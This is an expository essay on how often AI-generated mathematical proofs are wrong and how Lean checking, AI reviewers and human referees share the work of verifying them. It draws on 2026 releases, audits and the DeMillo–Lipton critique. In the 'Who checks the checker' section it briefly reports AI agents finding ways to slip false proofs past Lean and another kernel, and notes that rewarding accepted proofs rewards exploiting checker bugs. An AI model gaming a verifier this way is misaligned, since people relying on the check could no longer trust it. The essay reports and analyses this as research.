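Other proposals require much less work from authors than a complete formal proof. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, recommends in Proofs and Prompts that authors use AI to check their manuscripts before posting them, and to check their older papers too. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger privately that they already do so and sometimes catch serious mistakes. Gehrunger and colleagues tested a version of this on arXiv papers by asking a model to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

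Searching for counterexamples is a good choice because an author can often check one quickly, whereas a model's assurance that a proof looks right gives them little to check. However, authors who use a company's model have to give it unpublished work, a situation Alfes and colleagues compared to front-running. A reader objected under Gehrunger's post that mathematicians should stop using these companies' models.

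Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, wants AI-generated results to be checked in public. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people post these results and others examine them. A visitor might find a gap, correct it, point out that the result is already known, simplify the argument or certify that it appears correct. The site could record who generated, verified and explained each result, so that people would get public credit for checking. If a mathematician turned a 50-page machine proof into a clear five-page argument, Trombetti would count that as a real intellectual contribution. A public record of failed attempts might also save other people from paying to repeat them with a model.

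Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail. This is slop by the broad definition, since it leaves the checking to someone else. But Trombetti says that the proofs need checking, and nobody has to read them. The difficulty is finding enough people who want to check them, which has already been a problem for the Erdős problems website.

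### What supporters of checking concede

Many supporters of verification think correctness is not enough, as do those who want conditions on AI use. Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration's recommendations on disclosure and credit, and considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Trombetti thinks a formal proof alone does not teach students why a theorem is true. By contrast, some readers dismissed everything Karagila had written about OpenAI's work on the Partition Principle because Karagila would not read the Lean proof. Riehl's rule gives them little support, since it calls for readable prose as well as code.

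In *Mathematics and AI*, Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026), whose research area is affected by OpenAI's collection of results, expected the results to be true and thought people could and would check the Lean versions, but was less sure that the manuscripts would contain any proofs that lead to understanding. A formal proof also doesn't show that a result matters. In Blanchard's thread, Kevin Carlson predicted that judging a result's importance would soon be harder than checking its correctness. Baez expected that if universities and journals began to reward formal proofs, people would generate many rigorous proofs of boring results.

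Supporters also share some worries with those who want to keep AI out. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, because correct homework does not make a student a mathematician. Alper warns that companies could turn mathematics into a corporate business.

In a September post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao described another harm, which arises even when every proof is correct. Good open problems are running out, and even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret, against a long tradition of open science. Better checking would not remove that reason, and might strengthen it by letting a rival confirm a rushed proof sooner.

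## How often AI-generated proofs are wrong

AI-generated proofs need more checking the more often they are wrong, and their error rate depends on which proofs one counts. A laboratory that tries thousands of problems and publishes only its apparent successes should publish fewer errors than a person who posts whatever a chatbot returns, even if both use the same model. The University of Washington estimates that perhaps three quarters of AI proofs are correct, but nobody can test this because the estimate doesn't specify which proofs it covers. Several studies and releases since early 2026 give definite numbers, though most measure something slightly different from the error rate.

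### The Erdős problems in early 2026

Google DeepMind ran one of the first large trials. It used an AI system that worked in ordinary mathematical prose to screen 700 conjectures listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, and human experts evaluated the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that the researchers counted 13 problems as addressed. The system seemed to have found new solutions to five of them by itself, and it located previously published solutions to the other eight.

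Thirteen out of 700 is about 1.9%, but the survey warns against reading this as a success rate, because it combines solving problems with finding old papers and relies on the website's labels being correct. It isn't an error rate either, because it doesn't distinguish problems on which the system produced nothing from those on which it produced a convincing wrong proof that an expert had to read.

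On the website, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). This makes the old solutions less surprising. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the list were open in this sense. Sawhney and Sellke also found existing partial progress on ten problems and corrected a misprint in the statement of another. A model can correctly prove a misprinted statement without answering Erdős's question.

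Searching for machine-checkable proofs avoids wrong proofs almost entirely. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a search, in which an AI agent tried all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then added to a public library of formal conjectures. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. The proof assistant rejected every faulty attempt before anyone had to read it, so the search doesn't show how many wrong proofs the same system would have written in prose.

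### First Proof

First Proof comes closer to measuring errors, because experts read the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first round. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the problems come from specialised fields and need complete arguments, and that at least a couple had been open for years before the people who set them solved them. Experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, a machine-written summary of the announcement. People had also thought another attempt was correct, but later changed their minds.

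One of about six apparently correct proofs turned out to be wrong on further reading, so an early count of correct proofs is likely to be too high.

In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This figure overstates how often any one system is right. For example, if four systems each solved a quarter of the problems, independently of each other, together they would solve about 68%. A proof that earns a passing grade may also have flaws. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that referees in a test of this sort also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it.

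AI companies funded the test, which Weinreich criticised because the money became research grants for the referees. Any resulting bias would make the grades too generous, but the referees still failed every system on three problems. The small number of problems is a bigger limitation. At the 95% confidence level, five successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. First Proof alone could not have shown that the models improved during 2026, though later results leave little doubt that they did.

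### Results that OpenAI chose to publish

Around the beginning of August, OpenAI released ten results, including one on nonsofic groups, on problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI's model generated the arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each solution but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

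Ten formally checked results out of ten is an excellent record, and it shows that a company can publish reliable AI-generated mathematics if it picks its best results and checks them. But without the number of failures, readers can infer very little from it about what another user should expect from the same model.

The release of 6 October was much larger, and this time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. It gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups containing 722 manuscripts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimated the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

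Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had given a figure of 45% in an earlier announcement, so the rate depends heavily on the list of problems.

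A model that fails on more than 90% of problems can still produce very few wrong papers if somebody recognises the failures and withholds them. The number of wrong papers therefore depends on how well OpenAI separated its correct proofs from the rest.

### How many of the 722 have formal proofs

A Lean proof is the best evidence that a manuscript is correct, and most of the manuscripts had none at first. Leech and colleagues say that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Two days earlier, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had counted 162 out of 722, or 22%. OpenAI was still adding formalisations, which may explain part of the gap. The counts may also differ in whether they treat several manuscripts on one problem as one result.

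According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This mattered because the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match, but it mattered less for some results. One 199-page manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so there was little room for a mistake in translation. Someone outside the company also repeated the Lean check.

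This theorem also follows from Alpöge's later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, because if all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, none can have real part greater than 7/8. That confirms the manuscript's conclusion but not its argument. A wrong proof can reach a true conclusion, which is one reason that counting false theorems underestimates the number of wrong proofs.

The rest of the collection was available only in prose. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" and that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so few can be checked quickly by direct calculation.

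### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, which are eight-dimensional objects in algebraic geometry. Kontorovich had warned that a similar error, a wrong minus sign, could invalidate a theorem.

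OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a citation. A spokesperson said the company would correct the errors people found and withdraw any papers it could not fix. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at the frontier, and they are right that a repaired proof is no scandal, since human authors often revise their preprints too.

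The error rate of 0.4%, or three manuscripts out of 722, counts only errors that somebody found within a day. Aaronson (2026) wrote that day in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, had begun reading OpenAI's proof of it the night before and told Aaronson that it felt like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics". Moshkovitz could be fairly confident of the result because the proof has a Lean certificate. Without one, a reader of an equally confusing manuscript may need weeks to find out whether a strange step is wrong or just badly explained.

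If 42% of the manuscripts have sound formal proofs, the remaining 420 or so rest on prose alone. Of these, 21 are wrong if 5% have a fatal error, and about 105 are wrong if the University of Washington's figure of one in four applies. Three withdrawals on the first day are compatible with either estimate.

Errors can also spread within the collection, as the sign error did. OpenAI's 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so checking it requires checking all three papers. Those two results were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each paper had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the theorem has a complete proof would be only 86%.

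### Errors in ordinary papers

The nearest thing to a human baseline for AI error rates is a search for counterexamples in arXiv papers, which Gehrunger and four colleagues ran with GPT-6.1 Sol and published through MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. Gehrunger's summary in Proofs and Prompts compares 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 with 137 from August and September 2026. The paper counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

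| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

Before August, the model found at least one counterexample in nearly two thirds of papers, but most of these were minor errors that an author could fix by adding a condition. Only the major errors, found in about 6% of papers, are comparable to a wrong AI-generated proof.

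Even this is an imperfect comparison. The search looks for false theorems, so it misses true theorems with broken proofs. It also misses false theorems whose counterexamples the model can't find, and some are extremely hard to find, as with the Jacobian conjecture, which survived for 87 years. The true share of papers with a serious mistake could therefore be well above 6%, unless the model reported many major errors that didn't exist. Some of the earlier papers will also have had help from AI, so they are not a purely human sample.

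The rate of major errors fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, but the second figure represents only two papers out of 137. If the true rate had stayed at 5.95%, we would expect about eight papers with major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1%. So the rate probably did fall, but the true figure for August and September could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, an increase far too large to be chance.

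Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. In those two months, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged some use of AI. If exactly a quarter of the papers had gone through a perfect check and the others were no better than before, the share with no counterexample would have risen only to 52%. To reach 61%, about 39% of papers would have needed a perfect check, or more if the checks were imperfect. This is quite possible, because not all of the colleagues who privately told Gehrunger about such checks will mention them in print.

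If this is the explanation, the improvement is real but probably smaller than measured, because authors who check their work with a similar model will remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol is good at finding and leave the ones it misses. For comparison, Liu's checking system OSVerify let through 38% of the wrong solutions to First Proof problems when it had to accept nearly all the correct ones.

Gehrunger's other suggestion is that some of the errors may only have become harder for the audit to detect. AI has written parts of more of the recent papers, and another model may be worse at spotting its mistakes than those of a human author. The published percentages cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since they do not compare papers that disclose AI use with papers that don't. A change in the mix of subjects between the two samples could also have had some effect.

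### What ordinary users post

None of these figures measures how often people are wrong when they ask a chatbot to prove a conjecture and upload the answer. That rate can depend heavily on how many wrong proofs they catch before posting. Suppose a model correctly solves 9 problems out of 100, roughly the share on which OpenAI reported results in October. For half of the other 91, it reports failure, and for the rest it writes a plausible but wrong proof. A user who posts every proof will be wrong about five times in six. A user who catches 90% of the wrong proofs will be wrong about one time in three, and one who catches 99% will be wrong about one time in 20.

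The rate at which a model admits failure is invented here, and nobody seems to know the actual rate for real users. But the calculation shows how a mathematician with an inbox full of nonsensical proofs and a company with almost no errors on its record can both describe the same technology accurately.

The existing data mostly record successes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects AI-assisted claims about open problems from arXiv and lists the problem, the outcome and the models involved. One entry is a disproof of the Bernhart–Kainen dispersability conjecture, a 1979 question about drawing graphs, with help from five models made by three companies. Several entries are also on the Erdős list. The paper presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, and warns that they are not a definitive count of problems solved by AI. People also have little reason to write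 a paper about a problem their model failed to solve.

The community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems has a similar limitation. *From Solvers to Research* describes it as a record of very mixed activity, in contrast to First Proof's fixed set of problems and published referee reports. The wiki is useful for finding out what has happened to a particular problem, but dividing its successes by its entries doesn't give the chance that the next submission is right.

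Even a careful list of solved problems can be wrong. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open and recently solved research problems, dropped a group theory problem after an audit of the preprint that was supposed to solve it. The audit found that the group constructed in the preprint had a non-inner automorphism, meaning a symmetry that does not come from the group's own elements. Anyone who had counted the preprint as a success would have been wrong, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The collection also dropped a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

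### Measurements that would settle the question

The simplest way to measure the error rate in the October release would be to have experts referee a random sample of 100 manuscripts that have no Lean proof. They could publish the results, including the time each manuscript took. At the 15 hours per manuscript assumed earlier, this would take 1,500 hours and cost about $150,000 at $100 an hour, or 1% of the Simons Foundation's grant programme. If 10 of the 100 had fatal errors, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. This range is wide, but the estimate would be much better than one based on the errors that readers happen to report.

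INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, has already released the Open Proof Corpus, a large public collection of AI-generated proofs for competition problems, including some from the United States olympiad. Expert judges marked the proofs by hand. Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, who helped create the corpus, also worked on the arXiv audit. A similar corpus of research proofs would be far more expensive, because many people can judge an olympiad solution, which fits on a page or two, but only a handful may be qualified to judge a research proof.

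Formal tests are easier to check, but they don't measure how often a model's prose proofs are wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, chose Lean for its test on 68 Erdős problems because checking prose proofs takes so much labour. Fifty of the problems already had formal statements, and the group had AI write the other 18, while acknowledging that some might contain errors. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that a model gets no credit for a correct argument it can't formalise. Such a test therefore counts only the problems for which a model produces a proof that Lean accepts. To measure how often its prose proofs are wrong, people would also have to mark the prose proof it offers for every problem, including those it fails to prove in Lean.

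The arXiv audit needs a test of its accuracy. Its researchers could insert known errors, some written by people and some by AI, into correct papers and see how many the model finds. This would show directly what share of errors the audit misses and whether AI-written ones are harder for it to catch. Comparing each paper's first draft with the version its author posted after an AI check would show how much the checks improve papers.

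Figures for ordinary users have to come from arXiv moderators, journal editors and the keepers of the Erdős website, who see submissions that never become public, including those they reject. Experts could referee a random sample of one month's submissions without knowing which papers involved AI. This would give an error rate for AI-generated work and a human rate to compare it with. Authors would have to say privately how they had used AI, and they would need a promise that their answers would not affect decisions about their papers.

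## Whether machine checking removes the burden on people

If all of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean proofs, nobody would have to check the steps by hand. Someone would still have to check that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and how long this takes depends mostly on the definitions in the statement.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Lean accepts this theorem:

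```
theorem difference_is_zero (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
```

Lean's kernel correctly accepts the theorem, though most readers would call it false, since n − (n + 1) is −1. The natural numbers do not include −1, so Lean defines subtraction on them to give 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative, and this definition makes the theorem true.

The trick is easy to spot in a single line, but much harder to spot in a definition that a long proof relies on. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If pₙ is the nth prime, this can be written on paper as (pₙ − pₙ₊₁)² ≤ 4 for infinitely many n. The subtraction gives a negative number, but squaring removes the sign. Now suppose someone defines squaredGap n in Lean as (pₙ − pₙ₊₁)², using natural numbers. Lean's subtraction then gives 0 instead of a negative number, so the inequality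 holds for every n and the proof takes a few lines. The final theorem, that squaredGap n ≤ 4 for infinitely many n, still looks like the twin prime conjecture.

If the definition is near the top of a 100,000-line file, thousands of correct lemmas may separate it from the theorem. Lean's list of axioms does not reveal the mistake, because the proof makes no extra assumptions. The comparator catches it only if the separately written statement defines the gap correctly.

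Without reading the proof, a careful reader can find the mistake by tracing each term in the theorem back to its definition and trying a small case. For the primes 7 and 11, squaredGap should return 16 but returns 0. Many definitions in research mathematics, however, describe infinite objects that nobody can test with such a quick calculation.

### How much there is to read

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of this reading people still had to do for the ten results OpenAI released in August. They separate three questions about a formal proof. A computer can check whether every step follows. An expert who knows both the subject and Lean has to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal question. Mathematicians as a community decide whether the result is new and important.

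OpenAI had put the statements in separate files, as Kim Morrison proposed for amateur projects. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so people had to read only about a quarter of 1% of the code. The whole statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a question about infinite groups, was 223 lines, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person.

However, the twelve statement files contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's model had written to support 38 theorem statements. One file included its own definition of Turing machines, the idealised computers used in complexity theory. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard one. The table shows how long this would take at an invented rate of half an hour per definition.

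| Statement file | Purpose-made definitions | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sofic group | 3 | 1.5 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 | 1.5 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 | 11 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 | 20 |
| Spherical codes | 60 | 30 |
| All twelve files | 218 | 109 |

Kallel and El Louadi conclude that free machine checking only moves the work of verification to the experts who read statements, without reducing the total. The figures do not support this for every result, since checking three definitions is far less work than checking a proof that a non-sofic group exists. But the saving might be small for the spherical codes. Kallel and El Louadi also acknowledge that the count treats easy and hard definitions alike.

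The release's records list the whole development as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents reviewed it. A person may also have read the statements, but OpenAI didn't record that anyone did.

Careful people get statements wrong too. The theorem in Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the fraction of a ball of radius r that spheres can fill by π/√18 + c/r, but it allows a different constant c for each packing. In 2017 a mathematician named Scharf pointed out that the intended statement had a single c for all packings. A kernel cannot detect this mistake, because both versions are legitimate statements. The difference does little harm here because, for any one packing, c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the packing's limiting density still cannot exceed π/√18.

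### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Connes's conjecture concerns an algebra built from a group. The conjecture is that different groups always give different algebras if the groups meet certain conditions. A counterexample is therefore a pair of different groups that meet the conditions but give the same algebra. One condition is that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹, where g ranges over the group.

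Within a day of the August release, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups failed this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique looked machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found that the dispute was still unresolved and that some people were asking language models which side was right.

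Kallel and El Louadi consider this the kind of mismatch that takes the most work to check, because they think an auditor cannot settle it by reading the statement alone. That seems wrong, since by their own account the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. The theorem is only that groups with certain properties exist. If the 22 definitions are right and the kernel made no mistake, such groups exist, however OpenAI's model constructed them, and the critique must be wrong. Lean had reduced the dispute to a question that one specialist could have answered in days, but Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that any had.

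*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reports on the ten results. According to the only report on Connes's conjecture, the main construction is sound. Separately, a mathematician named Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found another pair of groups that disproves the conjecture, so it is false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. But OpenAI had claimed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, and Zhou's pair does not confirm that stronger claim.

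Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's May counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians accepted quickly. A group of them published a readable, checked version on the day of the announcement. They must have started beforehand, so the example shows how much it helps to recruit the right readers in advance.

### The argument from 1979

De Millo and Lipton's case against automated proof began with a paper about computer programs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), written with Perlis. They argued that a written proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. A mathematician first explains it to colleagues, then writes it up for referees. Readers put it in their own words, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and mathematicians grow more confident in the theorem as it survives this scrutiny and use. Gauss, for instance, found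 at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and others have since brought the total above fifty.

The formal verification of a program gets none of this attention, because nobody will read 20,000 tedious lines. De Millo and colleagues also doubted that a verifier would ever pass a large, real program. They imagined a programmer making change after change and getting the message "NOT VERIFIED" every time.

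Their own examples show how slowly the social process can work. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. American and Japanese topologists once published contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. A third proof eventually supported the Americans. If people had been able to formalise both proofs, a proof assistant would have exposed the bad step.

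The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in 1979. In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor*, he said the paper contained excellent observations but thought its conclusions about verification were wrong. He also objected that it offered a choice between ignoring verification completely and believing its most naive supporters.

DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to AI-generated mathematics in November 2026. They predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. That same month, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton's three main arguments do not depend on this prediction and deserve separate answers.

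### Who checks the definitions

DeMillo and Lipton point out that an AI model has to translate a conjecture into a formal specification before proving it in Lean. If the translation is wrong, the model may produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. They add that a specification for a research problem is itself a large and delicate piece of software. If a proof connects several fields, their definitions can interact in ways that nobody has studied, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly.

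Part of the answer is that prose proofs have the same problem. The main example, Euler's formula for solids, went wrong in prose because Euler never said exactly which solids he meant. Someone who states the formula in Lean has to define a polyhedron, and can then check whether a hollow cube satisfies the definition. They may still choose a bad definition, but other people can see which one they chose.

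*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on the Stanford computer science site, describes the division of work that supporters hope for, in which people check the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This works best when the readable part uses definitions that many people have already examined. For example, *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) comes with a Lean proof whose statements use only definitions from Mathlib, and the paper lists those statements as the part that a person has to read.

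Kallel and El Louadi raise a deeper objection, which they take from a 1988 paper by James Fetzer. A machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if someone first writes a formal version of the question. Someone must then check that version against the question, and the same problem recurs until a person simply judges that the words and the code mean the same thing. They are right that formal proof cannot remove this step, but a shared library lets people check a definition once rather than once for every theorem. For example, once specialists have vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, everyone who states a theorem about it can rely on their work. This is also why Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

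### Who checks the checker

A proof checker is a program that may contain mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that translate and run the code could be at fault. They describe how AI agents spent the summer of 2026 finding ways to get false proofs past Lean. The invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Nanoda, an independent checker, as well as Lean's own kernel. They also worry that one false result in a shared library could let people prove anything, because in ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every statement.

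However, their list of things one has to trust should not include the reasoning of the language model that found the proof, because the kernel's check does not depend on where the proof came from. That leaves the formal statement, the kernel, and the software and hardware that run the kernel.

The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This works only when the kernels have different bugs. If two kernels each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000 and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept the same false proof about one time in a million. If a tenth of the false proofs that one accepts also get past the other, this happens one time in 10,000. A separate checker gave the right answer in the case of the bug that Lean's developers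 fixed in July, but Nanoda did not in the case of the Collatz disproof.

A proof assistant still has an important advantage over a referee, because when its developers fix a bug, they can run every stored proof through the repaired kernel and see which ones fail. If a referee was careless, nobody can easily recheck all the papers they approved. Rerunning the proofs greatly reduces the danger of a corrupted library, but only for bugs that someone has found. A company that rewards its models for getting proofs accepted also rewards them for exploiting bugs that nobody has found.

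### What an unread proof is for

DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it, even when the definitions and the checker are perfect. They think it gives a single bit of information, verified or not, and is effectively useless if a student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. They challenge companies to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain one theorem and answer questions. Like Tao's suggestion that authors should be able to give a clear talk, this would be a good test of whether anyone understands the proof, though a bad talk would not mean the theorem was false.

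The class number paper shows that an unread proof can be useful. Its author started from an OpenAI manuscript with a Lean formalisation and wanted an explicit value for a constant in the argument. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the explicit version under the author's direction, and the new Lean proof reuses parts of OpenAI's code unchanged. The author chose to rely on the formal proof rather than the manuscript's text. The first proof thus helped produce another theorem without anyone needing to gain the insight that DeMillo and Lipton value.

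### AI reviewers

Most papers have no formal proof, so AI review may save readers more time than formal checking in the near future. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSVerify, the checking system from Liu's group, divides the job between two AI agents. One agent splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible mistakes in each. The other examines each suspected mistake and decides whether it is fatal, minor or not a mistake at all. The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

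Having a model propose and judge individual errors helped more than asking it the same question about the whole solution repeatedly. On solutions to First Proof problems, with at most 5% of correct solutions rejected, one model caught 36% of the wrong solutions when it voted 16 times on the whole solution and 58% when it proposed and judged individual errors. Increasing the number of votes on the whole solution from 16 to 64 made no difference.

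The developers also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints about major problems, including the unit distance problem and the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. According to Nie and colleagues, OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed that they were real. The main conclusions all survived revision, so the preprints would not have misled a reader who only wanted to know whether the main theorems were true, but someone who used a lemma from one of them might have relied on a mistake.

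The draft on the Manin constant shows more clearly the risk of trusting one kind of checker. The Manin constant compares two natural objects attached to an elliptic curve, and is conjectured always to equal 1 or −1. According to Liu, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra missed the draft's mistake in twelve rounds of checking. Human reviewers missed it too. OSVerify found it using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra.

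If each round independently had a 50% chance of finding the mistake, the chance that all twelve would miss it was about 1 in 4,000. Even at 20% per round, it was only 7%. So either the mistake was very hard for these models to find, or they tended to miss the same things. In both cases, twelve clean reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The draft on a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, which OSVerify rejected twice, had likewise passed three other AI reviews after its first repair.

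These examples come from OSVerify's developers, who had reason to choose successes, and Liu is also an author of the Manin paper. A pass from OSVerify does not establish that a proof is correct, since even its best version missed many wrong solutions in the First Proof test. But AI review has also been useful outside OSVerify. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) reports that ChatGPT found a problem in one of the author's own proofs and suggested the repair.

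Reviewers can also report mistakes that do not exist. An early audit of OpenAI's paper on quantum parallel repetition, the problem Henry Yuen had worked on, reported that one condition was reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF. The bar meant that an event failed to happen, so without it the formula gave the probability of success instead of failure. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and it was withdrawn after someone looked at the typeset page.

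A second check is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) show that the constant, ignoring its sign, must be 1 or 2, then rule out 2 with two arguments that use different geometry. An error in one of these arguments would not invalidate the other. Gauss did something similar on a larger scale when he gave several proofs of quadratic reciprocity.

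### What would show that less is left for people

Machines can now check every step of a formal proof, and AI reviewers find many of the mistakes in prose proofs. People still have to read the statements and definitions and judge whether a reported mistake is real. Reading the statements and definitions can be quite a small job. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) has a Lean formalisation written entirely by AI. Its author checked that the main formal statements, their definitions and two outside results used as axioms were correct, and did not review the rest of the formalisation. He also checked the written proof by hand.

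Kallel and El Louadi think machines cannot take over the reading of statements, even in principle. Their argument shows only that no formal proof can replace that reading. A language model that reads a paper and its Lean statement makes an informal judgment, as a person does, and its judgment might be as reliable. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in correct formal statements, such as a subtraction that stops at zero or two quantifiers in the wrong order. They could then compare how many mistakes specialists and AI reviewers find and how many false alarms each group raises, and record how long the specialists take. If the AI reviewers found as many mistakes and raised no more false alarms, people could leave much of the reading to them.

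A simpler measure is the number of purpose-made definitions per theorem, which was nearly six in the August release. If that number falls in later releases on equally advanced subjects, people will have less to check per theorem, but the total could still rise. The invented half-hour figure gives 11 hours per result for August. At that rate, checking the statements of all 372 results in the October release would take about 4,000 hours, even if every result had a Lean proof.

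## Whether submissions have outgrown the supply of referees

When a machine has checked a proof, a specialist still has to read the formal statement, and journals depend on the same specialists to referee everything else. The number of papers that need their time grew quickly in 2026.

### The growth in submissions

In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) reports that the mathematics section of arXiv grew from 4,040 papers in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, says that journals cannot absorb 50% more submissions and thinks that January 2027 could bring more than twice as many papers as January 2026, or over 8,080. At the average monthly growth rate from January to August, the number would reach about 8,700, so it would still more than double if growth slowed somewhat.

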